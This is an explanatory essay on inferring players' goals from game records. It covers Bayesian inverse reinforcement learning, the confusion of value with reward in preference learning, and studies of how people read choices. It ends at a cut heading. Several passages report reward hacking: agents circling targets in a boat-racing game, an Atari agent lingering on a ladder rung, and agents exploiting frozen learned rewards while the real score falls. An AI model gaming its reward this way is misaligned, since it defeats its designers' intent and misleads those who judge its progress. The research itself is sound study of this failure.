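# Terminal goals and instrumental moves in recorded game play

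## What a game record shows and what it leaves out

Inferring goals from game play means working out what a player wanted from what the player did. The usual evidence is a game record, the sequence of positions and moves preserved in a log or score sheet. Economists and computer scientists have both built methods for doing this, but the records they work from don't include the player's motives. A reader who assumes that every move shows what the player likes will often be wrong, as three records show.

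In Paris in 1858 the American master Paul Morphy played White against two amateurs, the Duke of Brunswick and Count Isouard, who chose Black's moves together. On move 16 Morphy let a knight take his queen, the strongest piece on the board, and on his next move he gave checkmate. A reader who saw only move 16 might conclude that he was careless or wanted to be rid of his queen.

The second record comes from a dungeon game of the kind that *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses to test its methods. The player collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Suppose a treasure chest is behind a locked door and the key is at the far end of the map. The log shows the player come within a few steps of the chest, turn round and walk to the far end. The player is probably going for the key, but a reader who overlooks the door and key could mistake the walk for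 indifference to treasure.

The third is very short, with two white moves, one black move and a result. On 19 September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world chess champion, played the lower-rated grandmaster Hans Niemann online. Leon Watson's *Magnus Carlsen resigns against Hans Niemann after ONE move* gives the whole game as 1. d4 Nf6 2. c4, after which Carlsen, playing Black, resigned. The Irish Times' *Magnus Carlsen resigns from rematch with Hans Niemann after opening move* (2022) reports that it was their first meeting since Niemann had beaten Carlsen earlier that month. Carlsen did not comment that day. A week later he said he was unwilling to play Niemann, whom he suspected of cheating. Niemann denied cheating in the earlier game, and Carlsen later accepted that there was no determinative evidence of it.

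### Ends and means

A player wants a terminal goal for its own sake and chooses an instrumental move for what it leads to. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* illustrates the difference with people who eat chocolate because they enjoy it but open car doors because they want to drive somewhere.

An observer can't always tell from an act whether the player values it as an end in itself or as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. Her choice looks the same either way, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. If she is offered a healthy ice cream, she will switch if she was eating vegetables for her health, but probably not if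 she prefers their taste. Similarly, a player in the dungeon who only wanted the treasure has no more use for the key once the door is unlocked.

### Position, reward and value

In game research, a position is everything about the current state of the game that affects what can happen next. In chess, that includes where the pieces stand and whose turn it is. In the dungeon, it includes where the player stands, whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. The legal moves are the moves the rules allow in that position. A policy describes how a player chooses among them by giving the probability of each legal move in each position.

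A reward function assigns each position or move a number for how much the player wants it for its own sake. The value of a position is the total reward the player can expect from there onward. Ramachandran and Amir write this total as R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) and so on, where s₁, s₂, s₃ are successive positions and the discount factor γ is below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. In a short game with a definite end, γ can be 1.

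The end of Morphy's game shows how much reward and value can differ. The reward is 1 for a position in which White has won and 0 for every other position. The last column uses the conventional count in which a queen is worth nine pawns.

| Position after | Reward to White | Value to White | Change in White's material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16. Qb8+ (White offers the queen) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 16... Nxb8 (Black takes it) | 0 | 1 | −9 |
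| 17. Rd8# (checkmate) | 1 | 1 | −9 |

After the queen check, Black's only legal reply is to capture the queen with the knight that was blocking White's rook. White then mates. The position after the capture therefore has zero reward and a terrible material count for White, but it has the highest possible value if White sees the mate. With γ at 0.9, the three values would be 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which makes no substantive difference.

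A state with negative reward can also lead to something good. Marklund and colleagues construct a world of three states with rewards of 0, −1 and a large number M, where a player can reach the third state only through the second. If M is 20, a single trip from the middle state to the third collects −1 + 20 = 19. A sensible player therefore heads straight for the middle state, even though nobody would want to be there for its own sake.

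Value is a forecast of reward, so the two should never be added together. According to Arbital, adding up instrumental values counts the same good more than once. In the table, the rewards add up to 1, for one win, while the values add up to 3.

### From moves back to goals

Reinforcement learning trains a program by starting with a reward function and looking for a good policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give chess as the standard easy case. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the program plays against itself until it is stronger than any human. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Games were an early application. Ramachandran and Amir suggested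 that poker programs could do better against human opponents by learning their opponents' preferences, including a fondness for certain hands.

Ng and Russell had already identified the main obstacle, which is that many different reward functions make any given policy optimal. Rawat and Rust give an example in which the reward for each move is the logarithm of the probability that the player chooses it in that position. Under the choice rule that most of the field uses, this reward function reproduces the player's behaviour perfectly. It does so by treating every move, including the queen sacrifice and the walk to the key, as an end in itself. This is reward-value conflation, which means recording something as wanted for itself when the player wanted it for what it leads to.

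Since the moves alone rarely single out one answer, Ramachandran and Amir proposed to compute a probability for each candidate. Their tool is Bayes' rule, which in this setting reads:

P(goal | moves) ∝ P(goal) × P(move₁ | position₁, goal) × P(move₂ | position₂, goal) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1. P(goal), the prior, is how plausible the goal was before anyone looked at the moves. Each further factor is the probability that a player with that goal would make that move in that position. Multiplying the factors assumes that the player keeps to one policy throughout, which is only roughly true of a chess player who discovers on move 10 that the opponent is weak.

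The rule needs a model of how goals produce moves. If players always chose the best move, a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. Ramachandran and Amir instead assume a noisily rational player, one who chooses better moves more often:

P(move | position, goal) = exp(α × Q(move)) / sum of exp(α × Q) over all legal moves

Here Q, the value of a move, is the reward at the current position plus the discounted value the player can expect from the next position. The number α measures how reliably the player finds good moves. At α = 0 every legal move is equally likely, and as α grows the probability of choosing the best move approaches 1.

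Suppose for simplicity that White had only two moves in Morphy's game, the queen sacrifice and a quiet move that keeps the queen. For a player who wants to win, let the sacrifice be worth 1 and the quiet move 0.5, and let α be 4. The probability of the sacrifice is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + e²) = 54.6 / (54.6 + 7.4), or about 0.88. For a player whose terminal goal is to keep the queen, the sacrifice is worth 0 and the quiet move 1, so the probability of the sacrifice is 1 / (1 + 54.6), or about 0.018. The sacrifice is therefore about 49 times as likely from a player who wants to win. A reader who began with even odds between the two goals should now be 98% confident that White wanted to win. For a reader who began 90% confident that White wanted to keep the queen, that figure should be 84%.

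Those figures depend heavily on α. If α is 1, which describes a much clumsier player, the reader who began with even odds ends at only 70%. An analyst who misjudges the player's skill will therefore infer too much or too little from each move.

Under Bayes' rule, a move that is equally likely under two goals doesn't change the odds between them. A player who wants the treasure and one who simply collects keys are about equally likely to walk to the far end of the dungeon, so that walk barely changes the odds. The walk back is better evidence. If a treasure hunter takes each step towards the locked door with probability 0.88, and a key collector, now indifferent, does so with probability 0.5, four such steps favour treasure by nearly ten to one.

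Ramachandran and Amir tested this approach on randomly generated problems of 10 to 1,000 states, with simulated players who fell somewhat short of optimal play. Their estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. They could measure this because they had set the rewards themselves, whereas a human player's true rewards are unknown. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still combines the same theorem with the same choice rule. It also notes that the probabilities of how the environment responds cancel out, which simplifies the calculation. In a game, the opponent's replies cancel out too, as long as they don't depend on the player's goal.

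Economists arrived at the same exponential formula in a different way, and they interpret it differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, the player always picks the best option, but partly for reasons the analyst cannot observe. Ramachandran and Amir attribute the same variation in moves to imperfect skill. Anyone studying a player's goals would want to know whether an odd move was a mistake or had a hidden reason, but the formula is consistent with both explanations.

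### Winning as an end and as a means

The queen example assumed that winning is an end in itself. That is reasonable within a game of chess, and it is true by construction for a chess program, because the programmer sets the reward. For a person, it is an assumption that depends on how much the analyst considers beyond the game.

The interpretation of a tennis player's choices can depend heavily on that boundary. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional servers by Anderson and colleagues, who assume that the server earns 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. Fixing the goal lets them use serve direction to infer what servers believe about their chances. But a game is part of a set, which is part of a match. A server who eases off in a hopeless game to save strength for the next one still wants to win the set or match.

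"Terminal" therefore always means terminal within some frame, such as the game, the match, the season, or a career. Winning is terminal inside a chess game but may be a means to prize money or a title outside it. Morphy may have wanted a quick win so that he could get back to the opera. Frederick Edge, who visited the duke's box there, recalled that Morphy loved music, played with his back to the stage, and wished chess at the devil. Historians dispute whether Edge was describing this game or another.

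### Other explanations for a move

Liking a move for itself is only one possible reason for playing it. Earlier in the same game, on move 8, Morphy could have won a pawn or more but brought out a knight instead. Emanuel Lasker, a later world champion, thought that taking the material would have been a butcher's method, not an artist's. By this explanation, Morphy chose the knight move because he liked elegant chess.

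The knight move may also have a practical explanation. Black's queen was blocking the bishop behind it, Black could not easily bring out the other pieces, and a lead in development may have been worth more than a pawn. The move may instead have been part of a plan. Two moves later White sacrificed the knight on b5 to open the attack on Black's king, and a player who already had this in mind would have wanted the knight out whatever he thought of elegance.

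A player can also misjudge the position without having any unusual preference. The greediest line allowed Black dangerous counterplay several moves deep. Someone who looked only two moves ahead would have seen the extra material but missed the danger. Another player might have overestimated the danger and declined a pawn worth taking.

The setting also matters. Morphy was playing a casual game against two amateurs during an opera, and losing would have had little consequence for him. With a tournament at stake, he might have taken the pawn and won slowly. The setting matters even more in Carlsen's case, because the position after 2. c4 was an ordinary opening and gave him no reason to resign.

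## How means are mistaken for ends when a reward is learned from play

A program can learn a reward function from people's opinions of play as well as from play itself. In a common method, people watch two short clips of a game and pick the one they prefer, and the program searches for rewards that would explain their picks. But people pick with the rest of the game in mind. Suppose one clip shows the dungeon player walking towards the key and the other shows the player walking away. Someone who wants the player to get the treasure will usually pick the first clip, although neither clip contains any treasure. A program that tries to explain the pick using only what is in the clips will assign the reward to walking towards the key, which is only a means of getting the treasure.

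*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a robot in a grid earns 1 in the top right corner and nothing anywhere else. People comparing two clips that both stop short of the corner would probably prefer the one in which the robot gets closer, though they would have no preference if they judged by reward alone.

### Two ways to score a clip

Let a clip pass through the positions s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Marklund and colleagues use a model of choice that Marklund and Van Roy had introduced in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). In this model, people add up the rewards along the way and then add the value of the position where the clip stops:

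people's score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(sₙ₋₁) + V(sₙ)

The usual learning method has no term for value. It treats the score as a sum of rewards and nothing else:

assumed score = r̂(s₀) + r̂(s₁) + … + r̂(sₙ)

Here r is the true reward, V is the value and r̂ is the learned reward. Under both formulas, the probability of choosing clip h over clip h′ depends on the difference between their scores:

P(h over h′) = σ(score of h − score of h′), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

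This is the formula for a noisily rational player with two options and α at 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The consequences are clearest when both clips start in the same position and last a single move. People then compare r(s₀) + V(s₁) with r(s₀) + V(s₁′). The reward of the starting position cancels, so they choose the first clip with probability σ(V(s₁) − V(s₁′)). The learned reward of the starting position cancels in the same way, so the program predicts σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′)). With enough choices to learn from, the program will match the true probabilities, and it can do that only if

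r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) = V(s₁) − V(s₁′)

If a chain of such comparisons links every position to every other, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. Marklund and colleagues prove this for an unlimited supply of choices. More data doesn't help, because the program has already fitted the choices perfectly.

In Morphy's game, the position after Black takes the queen would get the same learned reward as checkmate, since both have a value of 1. If the constant were zero, a program playing White to maximize this reward would collect more reward by prolonging a won position than by giving mate.

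### Stuck one step from the goal

How much damage this mistake does depends on the game. It does the most damage possible in Marklund and colleagues' three-state world, with rewards of 0, −1 and M. In the first two states, the player can stay or try to move to the next state. Trying to leave the first state succeeds with a small probability ε, while trying to leave the second always succeeds. From the third state, the player always returns to the first. The game never ends, so success is measured by the average reward per step.

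Let M be 20 and ε be 1/15. A player who always tries to move on spends an average of 15 steps in the first state, then one in the middle state and one in the third. The player collects 19 per round over an average of 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the most any policy can earn. The worst policy is to go to the middle state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose a program has learned every reward correctly except that of the middle state, which it puts at x. Under these learned rewards, staying in the middle earns x per step and going round earns (20 + x)/17 per step, so staying looks better when x is above 1.25. An agent trained on them then settles in the middle state, where its true reward is −1 per step. An error of a little over 2 in one state's reward, when the goal is worth 20, is enough to make the agent choose the worst policy instead of the best.

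Learning from single-step comparisons produces a much larger error than that. In an endless game the total reward has no limit, so Marklund and colleagues define value as the total by which future rewards exceed the best average reward, here 19/17. The table sets the value of the first state at 0, which doesn't affect the results.

| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
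| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 16.76 | 16.76 |
| Third (the goal) | 20 | 18.88 | 18.88 |

If asked whether the agent should stay in the middle or go on to the goal, the people whose choices produced these numbers would choose the goal 89% of the time. The program correctly learns that the goal is better, but it estimates the gap at about 2 when it is really 21. For an agent trained on the last column, the expected reward per step is 16.76 for staying in the middle and only about 2.10 for going round.

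Longer clips contain more actual reward, and the program then learns a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues measure the mixture by a number β, the degree of conflation:

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

The constants c (above 0) and k only rescale and shift the learned reward. At β = 1 the program has learned pure value, and as β approaches 0, the learned reward approaches the true one. With M at 20 and ε at 1/15, the agent gets stuck once β passes about 0.13. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any β, however small, the agent gets stuck in some version of the three-state world. M above 9/β² and ε below β/3 are enough, so for a β of 0.1 the goal could be worth 1,000 and ε could be 1/40. They prove this only for the three-state world, and they expect that real learned rewards will seldom fit the definition of β exactly.

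### Could rewarding the means be harmless?

Designers often add rewards for useful positions because an agent learns faster when it gets some reward before the end. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, such a reward leads the agent to the middle state and keeps it there. They therefore reject the view that these rewards will simply guide the agent along the route a person would take.

They identify two features of a game that make this likely: high-reward states are hard to visit often, and some state with high value but low reward is easy to revisit. Rewards that people write by hand can fail in the same way. In a boat-racing game, the designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets without finishing a lap. A simulated cyclist, rewarded for getting closer to a destination, learned to circle it. Designers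 can avoid this with potential-based shaping, which adds reward when value rises and subtracts it when value falls, so the agent gains nothing extra by going in circles.

The objection has better support in a related case. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, suppose that people judge a clip by how far its moves fall short of the best ones available. The advantage of a move is Q(move) − V(position), which is 0 for the best move and negative for any other. A program that treats these judgements as if they were based on sums of rewards will learn the advantage and use it as a reward.

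If the program learns the advantage exactly, the mistake doesn't harm the agent's play. The best move in every position has an advantage of 0 and every other move has a negative advantage, so the agent plays the best moves. In the three-state world, staying in the middle has an advantage of −2.12 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so the agent moves on and earns the full 1.12 per step.

The two results rest on similar assumptions about people. When each move has only one possible outcome and both clips start in the same position, the two models of choice give identical probabilities. The results appear contradictory because they depend on whether the program attaches its learned reward to positions or to moves. An agent can repeatedly collect a reward attached to a good position by staying there, but if the reward is attached to moves, staying has a negative advantage each time because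 it is a bad move.

In practice a program learns the advantage only approximately, and using that approximation as a reward can again cause problems. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the learned reward of every move doesn't change the predicted choices, so the constant can't be determined from the choices. A constant that is too high lets the agent gain reward by looping forever, and one that is too low makes it rush to end the game. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in 90 small grid worlds, using simulated choices. They compared an agent that used the learned advantage as a reward with one that played the move with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 tests, and in 73 of those the total reward available from loops correctly predicted which would do better.

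Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake is "not particularly harmful" if the designer deals with this problem. They partly fix it by including clips that continue after the game has ended, with zero reward for each further step. Even then, they found that the learned reward often gave the agent an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of the game. They consider it simpler and better to choose the move with the highest advantage directly.

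All of this concerns how well an agent plays. Advantage is no better than value as an account of what a player wants. If advantage measured desire, Morphy's queen sacrifice would be one of the most desirable moves on the board, but only because it wins.

### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known example from a real game comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. A neural network learned the rewards from comparisons between clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. Normally the network kept receiving new comparisons as the agent improved. In a separate test, the researchers froze a network from a successful run and used its rewards to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the network's predicted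 reward rose dramatically while the agent's real score fell.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe a video in which the agent stays at the top rung. They explain this by the same two features as in the three-state world: the agent can return to the top rung any number of times, but completing the level ends the game and all further reward. In Private Eye, the agent moves left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding, and sometimes jumps and misses. Marklund and colleagues think the network may also have rewarded near misses, which would be a different error.

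Ibarz and colleagues measured the rising predicted reward and the falling score. The ladder is an illustration from a video, and neither paper reports how much reward the network gave to the top rung.

Human foresight probably didn't cause the problem either. Most of the comparisons in the study came from a program that picked whichever clip scored more points, without predicting the rest of the game. The frozen networks apparently came from those runs, since the researchers chose the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human judges. Van Roy attributes the ladder to a 2017 experiment with human choices. But Ibarz and colleagues added Montezuma's Revenge to the earlier set of games, and Marklund and colleagues take the footage from the 2018 videos.

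Ibarz and colleagues attribute this mistake to poor timing in the learned reward. Comparing 25-step clips doesn't reveal which step earned the points, so the network can easily credit the steps just before it. An agent can then treat a means as an end even though nobody judged the clips by value.

The runs with human judges are better evidence that people do judge by value. Ibarz and colleagues told the judges to consider only the outcome visible in each clip, but they didn't keep to this. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't reduce the score, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a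 promising direction, and as a result it got stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

In those three games, agents trained on human judgements scored clearly worse than agents trained on judgements based on points. Some of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge came from simple labelling mistakes, which made up 5 to 10% of human judgements. In Pong, however, the judges preferred hitting the ball, which is useful only for what it leads to. Marklund and Van Roy's model would predict this preference.

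Continued feedback largely solved the problem in these games. When an agent began to exploit a flaw in the learned reward, people could rank the new behaviour lower in fresh comparisons, and Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation lasted only when the reward network was frozen. This worked because someone could see that the agent was doing badly, but a researcher who wants to know what a past player wanted has no new behaviour to correct.

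Marklund and Van Roy propose learning the reward and the value as two separate functions. Their choice model suggests why this can work. If two clips end in the same position, their end values cancel, so any preference between them must come from rewards along the way. In the three-state world, people could compare moving from the goal to the first state with staying in the first state. Both steps end in the first state, so their scores differ by 20, the true difference in reward. Single-step comparisons from a shared starting position can't supply this information, because the reward cancels and only the value is left. Marklund and Van Roy show that a program can recover people's goals this way even if their beliefs about the future are wrong, as long as their choices follow the model.

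### Inferring goals from moves

The theorem about learned value concerns choices between short clips, so it doesn't apply directly to a game record, where the evidence is the player's own moves. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead evaluates each candidate reward function by how a player with that reward would play.

IRL with a correct planning model avoids this error because it already accounts for what a move leads to and doesn't need to add that to the reward. In the three-state world, the comparisons produced a reward of 16.76 for the middle state, which predicts that a player will stay there. A player who wants the goal moves on every time, and each such move is evidence against that reward. Other wrong rewards may still predict the same moves as the true one, so ruling out this reward doesn't make the goal identifiable.

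In *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rucker, Watson and colleagues recorded two people playing a browser game in which players touch targets with a cursor. About five targets appeared each second, and each vanished after one second. Every target was worth one point, but Rucker and colleagues suggest that if an expert always went for nearby targets first, inverse reinforcement learning would learn that nearby targets have a high reward.

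An analyst who added a preference for nearby targets to the player's reward would mistake a means for an end, since a near target is worth no more than a far one. A player who only wants points already has good reason to take the near one first, because doing so leaves more time for others. The analyst needs to add the preference only if the planning model ignores the time it takes to move the cursor.

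Rucker and colleagues didn't test this. Their learned rewards depended on a target's place on the screen and on the cursor's movement at the moment of touch. They left out the layout of the other targets, partly because they "didn't want to accidentally learn a value function". They measured whether the learned rewards could help other people play better. New players saw targets whose points followed the rewards learned from one of the two experts, and the researchers counted how many targets the players touched.

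The results were small and mixed. In the first experiment, with 1,078 players, one reward function learned from the stronger expert raised the average to 35.1 targets, compared with 31.9 in the control group. The second experiment randomly assigned 2,021 players to groups, and the same reward function produced an average of 33.4 targets, compared with 33.1 in the control group. Only a reward function learned from the weaker expert produced a significant improvement in the second experiment. Rucker and colleagues prefer to treat such functions as information about behaviour because they doubt that observation alone can reveal what a person finds rewarding.

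### Ninety-nine dull days

Even a slightly wrong planning model can make a program mistake means for ends again. In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A program that infers the actual goal could get all 100 right, but a couple of small mistakes in its model of how the person works towards that goal would drop its accuracy below 99%.

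Bayes' rule makes the problem more precise. Suppose that if the person enjoys the task, each day of boring work has a probability of 0.99 and the change on day 100 has a probability of 0.01. Suppose also that if the person is working towards the goal and the planning model is accurate, what they do on each of the 100 days has a probability of 0.99. The first 99 days are then equally likely under both explanations, so they don't affect the odds. The change on day 100 multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by 99.

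If the planning model wrongly assigns a one-in-ten chance to the person taking any given day off, each day of boring work has a probability of only 0.9 under the goal explanation and counts slightly against it. Over 99 days, these small penalties multiply to odds of about 12,500 to 1 against the goal explanation. Day 100 still favours it by 99 to 1, which leaves the wrong explanation about 127 times as likely as the right one. A longer plan increases the error because it adds more days of penalties but still has only one day on which the goal is reached.

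The same thing could happen with a long walk to fetch a key. If the planning model predicts a slightly different route from the player's, a liking for the walk may fit the log better than a desire for treasure. The record must also be long enough to show what the player was working toward. Steinhardt and Evans point out that online services have far more short snapshots of many people than long records of one person. A chess score sheet normally covers the whole game, but a collection of clips may leave out the moment the player opens the chest.

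Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is much richer than their example. Someone studying for an exam chooses particular books and concentrates on weak subjects, and a program that had correctly inferred the goal could predict those details. They find this reasonable but doubt that it will always be enough, and they cite language modelling as a precedent. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet at the time of writing, models that treated text as a plain sequence predicted the next word better than models that used the trees. The trees mattered mainly in rare cases, which contributed little to the average score.

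The precedent shows that a simpler, less faithful model can predict better, but not how often this will happen with goals. In many games the details are informative. A player who likes walking has no reason to take the shortest path to the key, so an analyst who records the exact path can use it as evidence of whether the player likes walking. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the goal, which in their example would mean day 100.

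The wrong explanation leads to much worse predictions when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, a program that has inferred that the person enjoys the task will predict another 50 days of it. In the dungeon, it would predict that the player still fetches the key after someone has left the door open.

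## Reading a move against the position it was played in

How often a player makes a certain kind of move depends on the positions as well as the player. Someone who has sacrificed a piece in 30 of their last 100 games does not necessarily like sacrifices. If their opponents kept leaving their kings exposed, anyone who wanted to win would have sacrificed about as often.

It is more informative to ask how likely each move was, in the position where the player made it, under each goal. To compare two goals, A and B, Bayes' rule needs only the ratio of the two probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio is the evidential weight of the move:

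weight = log [P(move | position, goal A) / P(move | position, goal B)]

The weights of successive moves add up. A positive total favours goal A, a negative total favours goal B, and a move with a weight of 0 leaves the odds unchanged.

### Forced moves and moves that suit everyone

When a position allows only one legal move, that move has a probability of 1 under every goal, so its weight is 0. After Morphy's queen check, Black could only take the queen, so the capture is no evidence that the duke and the count were greedy for material. They could have resigned instead, so the capture shows at most that they were willing to play on.

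Chess players also call a move forced when every other legal move loses quickly. Recapturing a piece is often forced in this sense. A player who wants to win will nearly always recapture, and so will one who wants a draw or just a long game. A reader therefore can't tell from the recapture which of those three goals the player has, though it is some evidence that the player isn't trying to lose.

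A freely chosen move can also be weak evidence of the player's goal. The dungeon player's walk to the far end of the map, for example, suited a treasure hunter and a key collector equally well.

### Sound and unsound sacrifices

A sacrifice is sound if the player gets enough in return, such as a winning attack, and unsound if a good opponent can keep the material and survive. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a player likes sacrifices for their own sake or only wants to win, and gives each kind of player these probabilities when a sacrifice is available:

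| What the player does | Wants to win | Likes sacrifices | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a sound sacrifice | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.054 |
| Passes up a sound sacrifice | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Makes an unsound sacrifice | 0.05 | 0.80 | 16 | 2.77 |
| Passes up an unsound sacrifice | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −1.56 |

A sound sacrifice barely changes the odds because a player who wants to win and a player who likes sacrifices would both make it. An unsound one multiplies the odds that the player likes sacrifices, rather than wants to win, by 16. The natural log of the odds rises by 2.77 for an unsound sacrifice and by 0.054 for a sound one, so one unsound sacrifice is as much evidence as about fifty sound ones.

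Counting sacrifices can therefore rank two players the wrong way round. Suppose one player makes thirty sound sacrifices and passes up three unsound ones. The total weight is about −3.05, which is odds of 21 to 1 in favour of wanting to win. A second player makes only one sacrifice, which is unsound, and the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of liking sacrifices. The three sacrifices that the first player passed up matter most here, and a count leaves them out.

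These results depend on the 0.05 for unsound sacrifices by a player who wants to win. That figure has to include every time such a player wrongly thinks the sacrifice works. For a weaker player, who can't see far enough ahead to find the refutation, it might be 0.40. The ratio is then only 2, and the unsound sacrifice is as much evidence as about 13 sound ones.

### How people read each other's choices

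Ordinary observers seem to make similar corrections. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices that other people had supposedly made. About half the students saw choices between bags of candy. The chosen bag always contained a candy called X, and the students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked X.

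The researchers compared these rankings with a model that combines Bayes' rule with a noisily rational chooser. They illustrate it with a simplified case in which each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, and the prior probability that X is worth 2 is 0.40. After one choice, the probability becomes:

| Choice | Probability that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|
| A and X, over B and X | 0.40 |
| A and X, over B | 0.45 |
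| X, over A | 0.51 |
| X, over A and over B in separate bags | 0.56 |

The first choice doesn't show whether the chooser wanted X, because they would have got X either way. In the second, the chooser may have wanted A, or just more candy. The evidence that the chooser wanted X is stronger when X is the only thing in the bag, and stronger still when they passed up more alternatives for it.

For the full set of candy choices, the rank correlation between the model's order and the students' average order was 0.98, where 1 would mean the same order. The students gave the lowest ranks to the five cards with only one bag. They ranked these below cards on which every bag contained X, although under the model neither group is evidence that the person likes X. They gave the highest rank to a card on which someone had taken a single X instead of a bag of four other candies.

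Jern and colleagues also tried a rule based only on how likely the choice would be if X were the chooser's favourite. Its rank correlation with the students' order was −0.51. Someone offered a single bag is certain to take it, yet the rule counts that choice as strong evidence that they like X. An analyst makes the same mistake by concluding that a player loves sacrifices because a lover of sacrifices would surely have made this one, without asking whether everyone else would have made it too.

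The other students ranked choices between sets of electric shocks by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X. The model's correlation was lower, at 0.90. A rule based on a single feature of the card, fitted to each student's answers, did at least as well as the model for 21 of the 39 students in the final analysis. The task was also easier than reading a game, because each card showed every option the chooser had considered. An analyst can work out the legal moves from a score sheet, but the player may have noticed only a few of them.

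An earlier experiment suggested that even infants allow for circumstances. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this while her hands were holding a blanket around her, and others saw her do it with her hands free. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free used their own heads, compared with 21% of the others. The researchers reasoned that busy hands gave the adult an obvious reason to use her head, but if her hands were free, she must have had some other reason, and the method might be worth copying.

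Later work casts doubt on this explanation. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment and got a similar result. Of the infants who saw the adult with her hands free, 10 of 14 copied her, compared with 4 of 14 who saw her with her hands busy. They then gave a new group a five-minute warm-up to get used to the adult in her blanket. Her hands were still busy when she touched the lamp, yet 11 of 15 infants copied her. Beisert and colleagues concluded that the strange outfit had distracted the earlier infants.

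In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, half the infants in each group eventually copied the adult (10 of 20 when her hands were covered and 5 of 10 when they were visible). The groups were small, and the dispute has continued. A rival account holds that infants copy an action more readily when their own posture matches the adult's, but Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) questioned the evidence for that too in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*. The candy experiment is much better evidence that people, at least adults, correct for circumstances.

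### Telling strategies apart in a combat simulation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (Rucker, Adams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether inferred rewards reveal more than a summary of what a player did. The researchers simulated 36 matches between a red and a blue force on an open field, with a computer controlling every soldier. Red always attacked head-on. Blue assaulted in 12 matches, flanked in 13 and fell back in 11. The researchers recorded each soldier's position and health every three seconds, then tried to recover blue's strategy from the recording.

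They described each match in two ways. The first, which is close to counting, summarized the situations that blue passed through, using features such as the distance to the nearest enemy. For the second, they used IRL to find a reward function whose best policy would lead through similar situations. To do this, they built a simplified replay in which they could move one blue soldier while all the others followed their recorded paths.

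A classifier then learned from 35 matches and guessed blue's strategy in the remaining one, and the researchers repeated this for every match. It was right in 26 of the 36 matches (72%) using the learned rewards and in 22 (61%) using the summaries. Always guessing "flank" would have been right in 13. The learned rewards probably help, but a difference of four matches is too small to say how much.

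The researchers also sorted the learned rewards into three groups by similarity, without using the strategy labels. One group contained 9 of the 11 matches in which blue fell back, and another contained 20 of the 25 in which it assaulted or flanked. The remaining seven matches included all three strategies, and in each of them the two forces had started very close together.

In those seven matches, soldiers often died too quickly for the program controlling them to carry out much of its strategy. All three strategies led to much the same chaotic fighting, so the moves were weak evidence of the strategy behind them. The method still produced a reward function for each match, but those functions reflected the starting distance more than the strategy. An analyst who took them at face value would have mistaken the effect of the starting position for a fourth blue strategy.

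Even the successful guesses identify means rather than terminal goals. Rucker and colleagues treat winning as the goal in every match and use the reward function to represent the strategy, so a learned reward for being near the enemy shows only how blue was trying to win.

### Comparing a player with others of equal strength

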